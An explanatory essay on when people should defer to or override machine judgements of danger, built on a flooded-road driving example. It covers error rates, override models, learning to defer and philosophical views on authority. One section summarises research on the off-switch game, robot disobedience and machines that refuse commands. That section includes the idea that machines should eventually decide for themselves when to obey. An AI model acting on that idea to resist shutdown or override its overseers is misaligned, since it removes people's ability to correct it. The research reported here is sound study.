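# Human and computer judgement of danger, and when it is safer to defer to the machine

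## What is being compared

A hazard judgement is a decision about whether a situation is dangerous enough to act on. A driver makes one at the edge of a flooded road, a nurse when examining a feverish infant, and a social worker after a phone call about a neglected child. Software now makes all of these judgements too, sometimes only advising a person and sometimes acting directly, as when it applies a car's brakes. Anyone who works or travels with such a system has to decide when to defer to it (act on its judgement even where their own differs) and when to override it (act against its judgement). The subject draws on psychology, medicine, engineering, philosophy and law, and some of the disagreement arises because people use the same terms for different questions.

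An invented case helps to separate those questions. A parent is driving a sick child to hospital at night. The child is breathing fast and has stopped answering. On a low stretch of road, the car displays a warning of deep water ahead. In a harsher version, it also stops and will not continue. The parent looks through the windscreen and sees a wet road that seems passable, and the other route takes twenty minutes longer. The parent can also see how ill the child looks, which is private information, meaning relevant information that the person has and the machine lacks. The car may have sensor readings that a person could not get by looking.

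A US law of 2021 directs the government to require technology in new passenger cars that can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" when it detects an impaired driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, had still not issued the rule when it sent Congress its latest report, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). One unsolved problem is what to do when the car is already moving. Keeping a drunk driver from setting off probably works well, but stopping a car in its lane may create a new danger. A system that halts the parent's car is in effect judging two hazards, the water and standing still on a dark road with a sick child aboard.

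### Three questions in one

Asking whether the parent or the car judges danger better can mean asking which makes fewer mistakes on the same cases. Researchers could show both of them the same thousand wet roads, find out afterwards which were impassable, and count each one's mistakes.

It can also mean comparing the machine alone with an arrangement in which the machine judges first and a person may override it. The two comparisons can have different results. Even if the car is the better judge of water, a "continue anyway" button would prevent harm if parents pressed it mainly when the car was wrong. It would cause harm if they pressed it whenever they were in a hurry.

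Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* describes how manual control helped one astronaut and endangered another in the early American Mercury programme. The astronauts, recruited from test pilots, asked for manual control over capsules that engineers had designed to fly themselves, and they got some. When John Glenn's automatic attitude control began wasting fuel in orbit, he switched to manual and saved enough for re-entry. Scott Carpenter left the manual and automatic systems running together for ten minutes, ran out of fuel during re-entry and landed 250 miles off target. Any judgement of manual control therefore has to cover all the flights on which astronauts had it.

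The parent cares about whether this person or the machine is right in this case, rather than on average. Behavioral Scientist gives an example in which an algorithm is right 75 percent of the time, a human is right 65 percent of the time, and the human has a single case to decide. If the question has only two possible answers and the two judges err independently, they will disagree in 42.5 percent of cases, and the algorithm will be right in about 62 percent of those disagreements. Deferring to the algorithm is the better bet, but the person is still right in roughly three disagreements out of eight, and those three will feel to the person much like the other five. The article argues that a person can hardly ever tell which kind of case this is, because anyone who could predict such cases systematically could use the method to improve the algorithm. That argument is strong where both judges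 work from the same facts, but weaker where the person has private information, because nobody can use that information to improve the algorithm if the algorithm never receives it.

Averages also hide differences among people. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government in a response on self-driving cars that human driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions, and that aggregate comparisons may mask this. For example, an average combines a parent who drives the same road every day with one who has not slept for two nights.

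### Counting right and wrong judgements

Comparing judges requires counting two kinds of error. The table below uses invented figures for a car that has judged 10,000 stretches of wet road, 100 of which were truly dangerous.

| | Road was dangerous | Road was safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car warned | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Car gave no warning | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

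Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that a judge flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of safe cases that a judge leaves unflagged, here 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95 percent. The base rate is how common the danger is among all the cases judged, here 1 percent. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is a poor guide when the base rate is low. This car scores just under 95 percent, but a car that never warned of anything would score 99 percent.

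The share of warnings that are correct depends on the base rate, which is how often roads are dangerous. The car catches nine dangers in ten, but only 90 of its 585 warnings, about 15 percent, were correct. On a night of heavy rain, when one road in ten is dangerous, about two in three of the same car's warnings will be correct, even though its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. A parent who wants to know how good the car is at spotting water therefore needs a different number from one who wants to know how likely a particular warning is to be right.

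The same arithmetic applies to the drunk-driver detector on a national scale. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, the base rate is about one in 1,800. A detector with a sensitivity and a specificity of 99.9 percent would stop about 127 million impaired drivers a year and about 227 million sober ones, so nearly two out of three stopped drivers would be sober. NHTSA's own figure for errors at 99.9 percent accuracy is lower, at "millions to tens of millions" a year, but the agency does not show its calculation. It also says it knows of no technology that claims to come anywhere close to that accuracy.

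Sensitivity and specificity also depend on where the designers set the threshold. A typical system computes a score for each stretch of road and warns when the score passes some level. If the designers lower that level, the car will catch more floods and give more false warnings, but its ability to tell a flood from a puddle will not change. Researchers measure this ability with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a judge ranks a random dangerous case above a random safe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is suited to comparing two scoring systems because it covers every possible threshold and does not depend on the base rate. The parent cannot use it to decide whether to believe a particular warning, and a system with an excellent AUROC can still have a badly chosen threshold.

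People usually answer yes or no instead of giving a score, which complicates the comparison. A person therefore has one sensitivity and one specificity, while the machine has a range of pairs that depend on where its threshold is set. The fair test is to set the threshold so that the machine gives as many false warnings as the person does, and then see which catches more real dangers.

### Two directions of override

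Overriding a warning means going ahead even though the machine reports danger, as when the parent drives on into the water. Overriding an all-clear means stopping or seeking help even though the machine reports no danger, as when the parent brakes for a dark patch the car didn't flag, or takes the child to hospital after a symptom-checking app advised rest at home.

Psychologists who study alarms use the terms compliance and reliance, which Meyer separates in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is acting as a warning directs, and reliance is leaving off precautions as long as no warning comes. A sensible person may have a lot of one and little of the other, because they depend on different cells of the table. Calling this car trustworthy or untrustworthy in general therefore leaves out information. Compliance should depend on how often warnings are correct,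 which is 15 percent in the invented figures, and reliance on how often silence is correct, which is 99.9 percent.

The consequences of a mistake also differ between the two directions, often enormously. A parent who wrongly overrides a warning may drown, while wrongly overriding an all-clear usually wastes only a few minutes. An all-clear is also easy to miss as a judgement, because it often takes the form of nothing happening, which gives the person no moment at which to disagree. So evidence that people do badly when they override warnings is not evidence that they do badly when they override all-clears.

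### How much authority the machine has

The design of the car determines whether the parent can override it. A machine may advise and leave the action to the person. It may act unless a person overrules it, as when a car brakes by itself but stops braking if the driver presses firmly on the accelerator. Or it may act alone, as when a car will not move and has no override button. Machines with the same sensitivity and specificity can produce quite different results under these arrangements, because the person's role differs in each. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far, based on the premise that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, a parent whose car has braked for every flood in ten years may stop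 looking for water.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the standard engineering scale for cars, with six levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A level describes the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. Warnings and automatic emergency braking do not count as driving automation, because they intervene only for a moment. A parent whose car only warns of water is therefore driving in the ordinary sense.

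Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. In supervised automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed while a human must watch and be ready to take over. SAE International defines supervising as monitoring the feature, responding when it acts wrongly and doing the rest of the driving. A person who neglects this is still the driver. In driverless operation (Level 4), the car drives itself within set conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop, so everyone aboard is a passenger, even someone in the driver's seat. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* summarizes the difference as "you drive, you monitor" and "system drives, you ride". At Level 3, the car drives, but a person must take over on request. Level 5 would remove the limits on where and when the car can drive itself.

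A crash record from supervised cars therefore reflects the combined performance of the human and the system. If the human caught most of the system's errors, the record will make the system look better than it is, and if the human was asleep, it may make the system look worse. Records of driverless cars come closer to measuring the machine alone, but a human can still override a car's warning remotely. In one of the standard's examples, a Level 4 car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed.

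### Better than whom, at what, and where

Whether a self-driving car is safer than a person depends on which person it is compared with. The human benchmark is the human error or crash rate with which a machine's rate is compared. *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026) lists three versions on which British law reformers consulted: the car might have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. The average is the least demanding, because it includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. A machine could beat that average largely by never being impaired in these ways, and still judge a flooded road worse than a sober, attentive parent would.

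The Department for Transport proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard. Regulators elsewhere have chosen similar wording. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. The rules require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Such wording can be interpreted in many ways. According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority reads "careful and competent" as the proficiency of someone who would qualify to train as a driving examiner, which is closer to an expert than to an attentive ordinary motorist.

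Evaluators must also choose between judging conduct and counting results. The British proposal describes behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. It rests on the assumption that cars that behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. That seems plausible, but machines may make mistakes that no careful human makes, and a test based on careful human driving could miss them.

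A comparison also has to specify the harm. A car might rarely crash but often get stuck in awkward places. For the parent on the flooded road, the harms are drowning, being stranded and the child arriving too late, and only drowning would be likely to appear in a crash record. Finally, a comparison has to specify the operating domain, which is the places, roads and conditions for which an automated system is built and tested. SAE International's examples include a vehicle confined to one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. A perfect record there would not show how safe the vehicle would be on a flooded road.

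### What each kind of evidence can show

The most direct way to compare human and machine judgement is to give both the same cases and score them against what later happened. Diagnostic studies do this for illness, measuring sensitivity and specificity against a reference diagnosis, but their results apply only to patients like those in the study. These comparisons don't show what people will do once they can override the machine. Experiments can, because a researcher can randomly choose who gets an override, although participants rarely face stakes as high as those of a parent driving with a child.

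Records from courts and child-protection agencies document officials overriding risk scores in cases with real consequences. They contain only half of the comparison, because when an official overrides a score and removes a child from home, nobody observes what would have happened had the child stayed. Crash records measure actual harm over millions of miles, but they need a human benchmark from the same kind of roads. An accident investigation can reconstruct minute by minute how a driver or pilot came to distrust a correct warning or trust a faulty one. It can't show how often overrides end badly, since investigators seldom hear of the ones that ended well. Data collected over time can show whether machines are improving relative to people, provided that the measure and the cases have stayed the same.

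Researchers can use a formal model to work out the conditions under which an override helps, then check whether those conditions hold. Philosophical, legal and moral reasoning addresses the questions that remain once the error rates are known, such as whether a parent who has good reason to think the car is a better judge of water may still risk the child's life by relying on what they see through the windscreen.

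## Formal models of when an override helps

A right to override can change the outcome only when the person and the machine disagree, so its value depends on how accurate each is in those cases. Average accuracy is a poor substitute. Two judges who are each right 95 percent of the time may make exactly the same mistakes, in which case neither can correct the other, or entirely different ones, in which case each is right whenever the other is wrong.

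A false stop and a missed danger rarely do equal harm, so knowing whether the person or the machine is usually right when they disagree isn't enough to decide which to follow.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a false stop (stopping for a danger that isn't there) does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does L units. If the probability of danger is p, the expected harm is 1 − p from stopping and p × L from going on. Stopping therefore does less harm on average when p × L is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when the odds of danger, p / (1 − p), exceed 1 / L. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false stop, a driver should stop whenever the odds of danger exceed 1 to 100, which is a probability of just under 1 percent.

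*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) uses the same kind of threshold for a manager deciding whether to hire a worker who may be good or bad. The ideal decision in this model uses a probability based on everything the algorithm and the manager know between them. A driver who applies the threshold only to their own estimate of the danger does not meet this condition, because they ignore the machine's evidence.

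### A worked example

In this invented example, 200 of 10,000 stretches of road are dangerous. The machine has 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, and the human has 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. Their errors are independent given the true state of the road, so a dangerous stretch that the machine misses is no harder for the human than any other dangerous stretch. The machine catches 190 of the 200 dangerous stretches, and the human misses a fifth of those, leaving 38 that only the machine flags. The other cells are calculated the same way.

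| | Dangerous | Safe | Stop if L exceeds about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are alarmed | 152 | 49 | 0.3 |
| Only the machine warns | 38 | 441 | 11.6 |
| Only the human is alarmed | 8 | 931 | 116 |
| Neither is alarmed | 2 | 8,379 | 4,190 |

When only the machine warns, the human is right in 441 of 479 cases, or 92 percent. A driver who kept a tally would find that nearly all the warnings they had doubted were false. Ignoring those warnings would still be a bad mistake at an L of 100, because it would avoid 441 false stops but miss 38 dangers, which together are as bad as 3,800 false stops.

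When only the human is alarmed, the machine's all-clear is right more than 99 percent of the time. Stopping on the human's alarm is worthwhile only if L exceeds about 116, ten times the threshold for heeding the machine's warning. So ignoring a warning and ignoring an all-clear need different standards.

The total costs of different arrangements make this plainer.

| Arrangement | False stops | Missed dangers | Cost if L = 5 | Cost if L = 50 | Cost if L = 1,000 |
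|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 980 | 40 | 1,180 | 2,980 | 40,980 |
| Machine alone | 490 | 10 | 540 | 990 | 10,490 |
| Human may cancel warnings | 49 | 48 | 289 | 2,449 | 48,049 |
| Human may add stops | 1,421 | 2 | 1,431 | 1,521 | 3,421 |

Although the human in this example is worse than the machine on both measures, letting the human add stops cuts the overall loss by two-thirds when L is 1,000, while letting the human cancel warnings more than quadruples it. When L is 50, the best arrangement is to allow no override. If the human can do both and overrides the machine at every disagreement, the results are the same as for the human alone.

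The same asymmetry appears when judgements come in degrees, as real ones do. In an example from *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), the human sees a signal H, the machine receives a signal M, and the outcome is bad when the two add up to 1 or more. If the signals are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and playing safe is better once the probability of a bad outcome passes 10 percent, a human with no machine should play safe when H exceeds 0.1. If the machine reports only whether M is above one half, the human should play safe when H exceeds 0.05 after a warning and 0.55 after an all-clear.

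That model also accounts for blame. People may be blamed more for a mistake if they overrode the algorithm than if they followed it. If so, they will follow it in some cases where the odds favour an override.

### Shared errors and private information

Human and machine errors are often not independent. Glare or darkness, for example, may cause a camera and a driver to make the same mistake. Suppose that each judge keeps the same sensitivity and specificity, but their errors now overlap more. The human misses eight of the ten dangers the machine misses, rather than the two expected under independence, and shares half of the machine's false warnings, rather than a tenth. When only the human is alarmed, 2 cases are dangerous and 735 are safe, so stopping is worthwhile only if L exceeds about 368. When only the machine warns, 32 cases are dangerous and 245 are safe, and the threshold falls to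 about 7.7. In this example, shared errors widen the range of stakes over which the driver should follow the machine.

Private information can shift the odds much further in the other direction, toward danger. After an all-clear from the machine, 10 dangerous roads and 9,310 safe ones remain, so the odds of danger are 1 to 931. The human's ordinary sense of alarm is eight times as common on dangerous roads as on safe ones, which raises the odds to about 1 to 116. If an oncoming driver instead tells the parent on the flooded road that the bridge is out, and such a report is 500 times as common when the road is dangerous, the report on its own raises the odds to about 1 to 2, and almost any value of L justifies stopping.

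Private information good enough to override a warning is harder to find. After a warning, the odds of danger are 190 to 490. If the parent has just watched a similar car drive through the water, and this sight is 50 times as common on safe roads as on dangerous ones, the odds fall to about 1 to 129. A parent who counts a drowning as 1,000 times as bad as a delay should still turn round, though the same odds would be reassuring if the worst outcome were minor water damage.

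The parent also knows how ill the child looks, which makes a false stop more harmful but is not evidence about the depth of the water. If delay is ten times as harmful as on an ordinary trip, and the harm from driving into deep water is unchanged, L drops from 1,000 to 100. With the invented figures, the parent should then no longer act on vague unease when the car reports no danger, because 100 is below 116. The parent should still obey the car's warning, because 100 is well above 11.6.

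### Why confidence is a poor guide

Letting the more confident judge decide can be less accurate than relying on either judge alone, even when both report their confidence accurately. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a more general result, which also covers averaging and majority vote. Any fixed rule that turns the judges' probabilities into a yes or a no will, in some settings, be less accurate than the worst judge, unless it essentially always follows the same judge. The proof counts all errors equally and assumes that every judge is calibrated, meaning that among the cases to which a judge assigns a 70 percent chance of danger, 70 percent are dangerous.

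A judge who is well calibrated over all cases can still be badly calibrated in those where the machine disagrees. Suppose a driver considers each of 1,000 roads 95 percent likely to be safe, and 950 of them are. If the machine warns on 45 of the 50 dangerous roads and 30 of the safe ones, the driver is 95 percent sure in all 75 disagreements but right in only 30.

Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which combining judges has worked elsewhere. One is that the judges are independent, and the other is that data exist to show how their answers relate to the true outcomes. The example of the invented roads yielded a clear rule only because it assumed both, and a driver on a real road cannot count on either.

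The theorem has one exception. When a calibrated judge is completely certain, it is safe to follow, because nothing the other judge reports can make that certainty wrong. Peng and colleagues suggest giving the decision to one party and letting the other correct only obvious mistakes. A person would find it hard to meet the standard for making these corrections, since calibrated certainty means never being wrong when certain.

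### The broken-leg case

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared clinical judgement with statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the classic example of an obvious mistake. A formula puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90 percent. Someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg, and any sensible person would override the formula. A broken-leg case is one in which a single rare fact, missing from the formula, makes its prediction wrong.

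The example shows that some overrides are correct. A general right to override is harder to defend, because people who have it will also override the machine when it is correct. Let q be the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, h the share of those errors that the person overrides, and f the share of the machine's correct judgements that the person overrides. If all errors are equally serious and there are only two possible answers, the right to override reduces total errors when q × h is greater than (1 − q) × f.

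*Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports an experiment in which people identified animals or compared the sizes of crowds with the help of machine recommendations. Participants rejected 28.7 percent of the incorrect recommendations and 9.5 percent of the correct ones. They were three times as likely to reject a bad recommendation as a good one, but under the formula these rates imply that rejections do more good than harm only if the machine is wrong at least a quarter of the time. This break-even rate is about 30 percent for the animals and 21 percent for the crowds. Participants did better with errors that the researchers classed as abnormal, but even for those the break-even rate in the crowd task is about 19 percent.

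A more disciplined person could justify the right to override with far fewer machine errors. Someone who overrode nine in ten of the machine's errors and only one in 1,000 of its correct judgements would break even if the machine erred once in about 900 cases. Restraint matters most here, because raising h, the share of errors overridden, from 90 to 100 percent barely changes the result, whereas raising f, the share of correct judgements overridden, from one in 1,000 to one in 100 means that the machine has to err about ten times as often for the person to break even.

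The condition also changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If the machine errs once in 1,000 cases and people override it at the rates in *Misplaced Trust*, overriding helps only if each error they correct would have done at least about 330 times as much harm as each error they introduce. Overriding an all-clear could meet this condition, but overriding a warning could not if a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm.

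Whether people can recognise broken-leg cases is therefore a question about f as much as h. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found some evidence of discernment outside the laboratory, as child-protection hotline staff followed a risk tool less often when its displayed score was wrong.

Meehl came to favour a different remedy for exceptions that recur. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) proposed adding to the formula the facts that clinicians consider important, including a clinician's overall impression of a patient, and then testing whether those facts improve the predictions. They also pointed out that when a clinician with more information beats a formula, it is unclear whether the clinician combined the facts better or the formula would have won with the same facts.

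Once cars receive road reports, a washed-out bridge can become an input to their software. But a fact that occurs once in a million trips leaves too few examples for anyone to estimate its weight, so overrides remain useful in those cases.

Overrides may also be scarce, because a supervisor tolerates only so many or because each one uses up a hospital bed. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed period. The best policy is to override only when the gain exceeds the value of keeping that override for later. Suppose one override is left for two cases, and each case has a 99% chance of offering a gain of 1 and a 1% chance of offering a gain of 1,000. Keeping the override for the last case is worth about 11 on average, so the caseworker should not use it on the first case for a gain of 1. Saving overrides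 is therefore worthwhile when rare cases carry very large gains, as broken-leg cases in hazard judgement often do. The model assumes that the caseworker sees each gain correctly and never overrides by mistake.

### Learning to defer

Engineers can also train a system to decide which cases to judge itself and which to hand to a person. This approach, called learning to defer, goes back to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

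In learning to defer, the machine should hand over a case when the person is more likely than the machine to be right about cases of that kind. A simpler rule would be to hand over every case in which the machine is unsure. That would waste the person's time on cases that people also find hard, and the machine would keep cases in which it is fairly sure but the person would do better. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states that if there is a fee for consulting the person, the expected reduction in loss must exceed it.

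Training requires records of the facts of each case, the person's answer and the true outcome. The system incurs a penalty for its own mistake when it keeps a case and for the person's mistake when it hands the case over. Mozannar and Sontag treat "hand over" as one more possible answer. A count of mistakes is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps, so they replace it with a smooth substitute that leads to the best hand-over rule given enough data and a flexible enough model.

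An invented example shows the possible gain from handing some cases to the human. On open roads, the machine is right 97 percent of the time and the human 90 percent. Under trees, which account for a tenth of cases, the machine drops to 70 percent and the human to 85 percent. Overall, the machine alone is right in 94.3 percent of cases and the human alone in 89.5 percent. A system that hands the human only the roads under trees is right in 95.8 percent, without anyone having to notice a mistake in the moment.

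Newer work deals with complications that a hospital or a car fleet would meet quickly:

- **Existing systems.** *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes a two-stage version in which the predictors are already fixed and only the hand-over rule remains to be learned.
- **Several experts.** Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that adding experts can degrade the system's own predictions, because it must also learn which expert to trust.
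- **Changing experts.** *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes tests in which the experts' skill and availability both drift, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) takes up the same problem. A driver after two sleepless nights is not the judge on whom the system trained.

Disagreement between human and machine is, on its own, a weak reason to call in a person. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tests a rule that seeks human input where the system predicts the largest gap between human and machine scores. This rule can select questions on which the two differ widely but neither answer has any bearing on the outcome. Rules that also weighed how well the human's answer predicted the outcome did consistently better.

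The hand-over rule can use only what the machine observes, which limits it in the broken-leg case. It can learn that people do better under trees, but not that this particular parent has just heard about the bridge. So even a system that allocates cases well may need a way for the person to interrupt.

An adviser can apply a related idea by choosing when to give no advice. McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The best-performing algorithm was built on the assumption that people would follow its advice only where they were uncertain. People who received that advice did better than both unassisted people and the best algorithm alone.

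### When a machine should yield to a person

The converse question is when a machine that could resist an override should accept it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot's only goal is to benefit the human, but it is uncertain how much the action would help her.

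Suppose the robot assigns an 80 percent chance to the action being worth +10 to the human and a 20 percent chance to its being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human who knows the true value will allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad result. Waiting helps because the human's decision provides information about what she wants.

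The result weakens as the human becomes less reliable. In a simplified version with the same numbers, if the human makes the wrong choice in a share e of cases, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot does better by acting alone once e exceeds a third. If the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good, an error rate of only 2 percent is enough to make acting alone better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach.

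Their treatment of human error assumes that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise and that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a human with limited rationality who communicates her preferences to the machine. They too find that the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

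The basic game also assumes that the human knows what the action would lead to. This assumption suits a disagreement about what she wants much better than a disagreement about how deep the water is. If the car has measured the depth and the parent sees only a reflection, the parent's decision to cancel the warning carries little information about the flood. Conversely, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that knew the human's goals perfectly could still make a disastrous choice if it lacked a key fact that she had.

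Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extend the question to a long series of orders. The human knows her own values but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve them, and the robot infers those values from her orders. They define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as how much more benefit the robot produces than it would by always following orders.

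"Should Robots be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that an ideal robot, acting on its best estimate of the human's values given all her orders so far, never does worse on average than an obedient one. The ideal robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that serve the human best. When the human is more erratic, the robot can eventually improve more on obedience, but it takes longer to do so because her orders are poorer evidence of her values.

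All of this assumes the robot has the right model of the human. Suppose a car models its passengers as wanting only a shorter journey and lower fuel use. Waiting at the roadside while a parent attends to a child can never be the best action under that model, so the car will never obey an order to do so. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about obeys less than it should, and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. A robot whose model includes things the human doesn't care about obeys more, and still does better than one that always obeys.

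Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect the fault. A robot that adopts whichever values make the human's past orders most probable should nearly always obey her first order. If it refuses first orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

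Some machines are designed to refuse commands. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compares a robot that carries out every command with one that refuses whenever its estimate of the risk passes a fixed threshold, such as when a supervisor orders it to lift a crate heavier than its rated capacity. The fixed threshold applies the rule about odds and costs, using a value of L chosen by the designers. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) point out that such machines will sometimes be wrong and that operators should not accept every refusal. A car that refuses to enter the water may well estimate the depth better than the parent does, but its designers set the threshold without knowing that a seriously ill child would be on board.

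## Philosophical arguments about deferring to a better judge

A parent who accepts that the car judges floods better can still see the road and have an opinion about it. Some philosophers think the parent should set that opinion aside entirely, while others think it should count for something, though perhaps not much. They developed these positions with governments, doctors and priests in mind, but the dispute also matters for overrides, because a parent whose opinion counts for nothing can never have grounds to override the car.

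### Replacing one's own reasons

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, asked how subjecting one's will to someone else's could ever be justified, a question he revisited in *The Problem of Authority*. His answer centres on the normal justification thesis, which *The Service Conception* sets out as one of several conditions for authority. This condition is met if a person would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by letting the authority guide her. A driver has reasons not to drown and not to be late, whatever the car displays. If she would act better on those reasons by obeying the car than by judging roads herself, the car meets this condition.

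Raz also held that an authority's directive should replace a person's own reasons instead of joining them, a view known as preemption. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended it from action to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she says she aims to defend belief on authority against the modern assumption that the self is the final authority over itself. On her account, another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by adopting it than by working it out myself. I should then adopt it without weighing it against my other reasons. I remain aware of those reasons but may not use them, much as a driver in a hurry still stops at a red light.

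Arnon Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), accepts that an authority's word replaces one's own reasons, but argues that in moving from law to belief, Zagzebski overlooks important differences between political authority and authority over belief. For example, a red light is useful partly because everyone obeys it, but obeying a flood warning doesn't make it more accurate.

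The main argument for preemption is about track records. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Raz's version, which compares always following the authority with merely giving its view extra weight. Suppose the car and the parent disagree 100 times, and the car is right 62 times. A parent who always defers will be right 62 times. A parent who gives the car's view extra weight but still overrules it in 30 cases will be right in about 11 of those 30 and about 43 of the other 70, about 55 in total.

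This result depends on the 30 being a representative sample of the disagreements. Raz assumes this when he supposes that no other relevant information is available. The argument therefore shows that a person should not disregard the better judge at random, but it leaves open whether some people can choose the right occasions to do so.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to choose green about three-quarters of the time, so they are right only 62.5 percent of the time if they can't predict the individual flashes. Lackey also cites Paulina Sliwa's point that someone who suspects their judgement is biased can't remove the bias by thinking longer, because the extra thinking may be biased too. The parent badly wants the road to be passable, so looking at the water for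 another minute may only give them more reasons to drive on.

### Weighing everything

On the total-evidence view, an authority's judgement is evidence, often very strong evidence, which a person should weigh with everything else they know. Lackey compares experts to advisers. Jurors hear experts from both sides of a trial and then have to assess all the evidence themselves. The earlier calculations of the odds of a flood followed this view, because the car's all-clear, the driver's unease and the report about the bridge each changed the odds.

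Lackey points out that the track-record argument does not require anyone to discard their own reasons. A person could keep them but give the authority's view enough weight to always outweigh them, and the results would be the same. She also thinks people could do better than the rats by following an authority except when they know it is wrong or when its judgement seems highly doubtful. The exception for knowledge is as hard to use as the earlier one for complete certainty, because a driver often can't tell knowing from feeling sure. A driver could apply the exception for doubtful judgements, but it would improve on constant deference only if the driver's strong doubts were usually correct.

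A better argument for preemption is that it avoids counting the same evidence twice. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, argue that an authority's belief gives a layperson reason to think that someone has already evaluated her evidence better than she can. In the earlier figures, the odds of danger after an all-clear were 1 to 931, and a driver's unease raised them to about 1 to 116. But if the unease comes from a gleam on the road that the car's camera also recorded and the software weighted correctly, the odds should stay at 1 to 931, because they already account for the gleam.

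Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that an expert's judgement displaces a layperson's reasons only if the layperson has no cause to think that she holds relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert drew on reasons from outside the field, or that the same evidence allows several equally rational answers. With these limits, preemption and the total-evidence view give similar advice in many cases. Both allow a parent who has just heard that the bridge is out to use that fact. They still disagree about a parent who has looked at the same water as the car and reached a different conclusion. Preemption gives the parent's own assessment no weight, while the total-evidence view may give it a little.

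### When the authority goes badly wrong

Lackey's central objection is that preemption leaves people unable to notice a terrible mistake. Suppose a woman regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons on the subject, she has no grounds left for rejecting the claim. Lackey doubts that it could even strike her as outrageous, since it is outrageous only in light of other things she knows. The problem is worse in an insular group, because the group has also shaped its members' standards for deciding whom to trust.

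Zagzebski had anticipated part of this objection. She replies that a patient prescribed 4,000 pills an hour for life will trust her own belief that the dose is too high more than her judgement that the physician is an authority, so she can stop treating the physician as one. Lackey answers that the patient has then weighed her own evidence against the physician's word, which preemption forbids.

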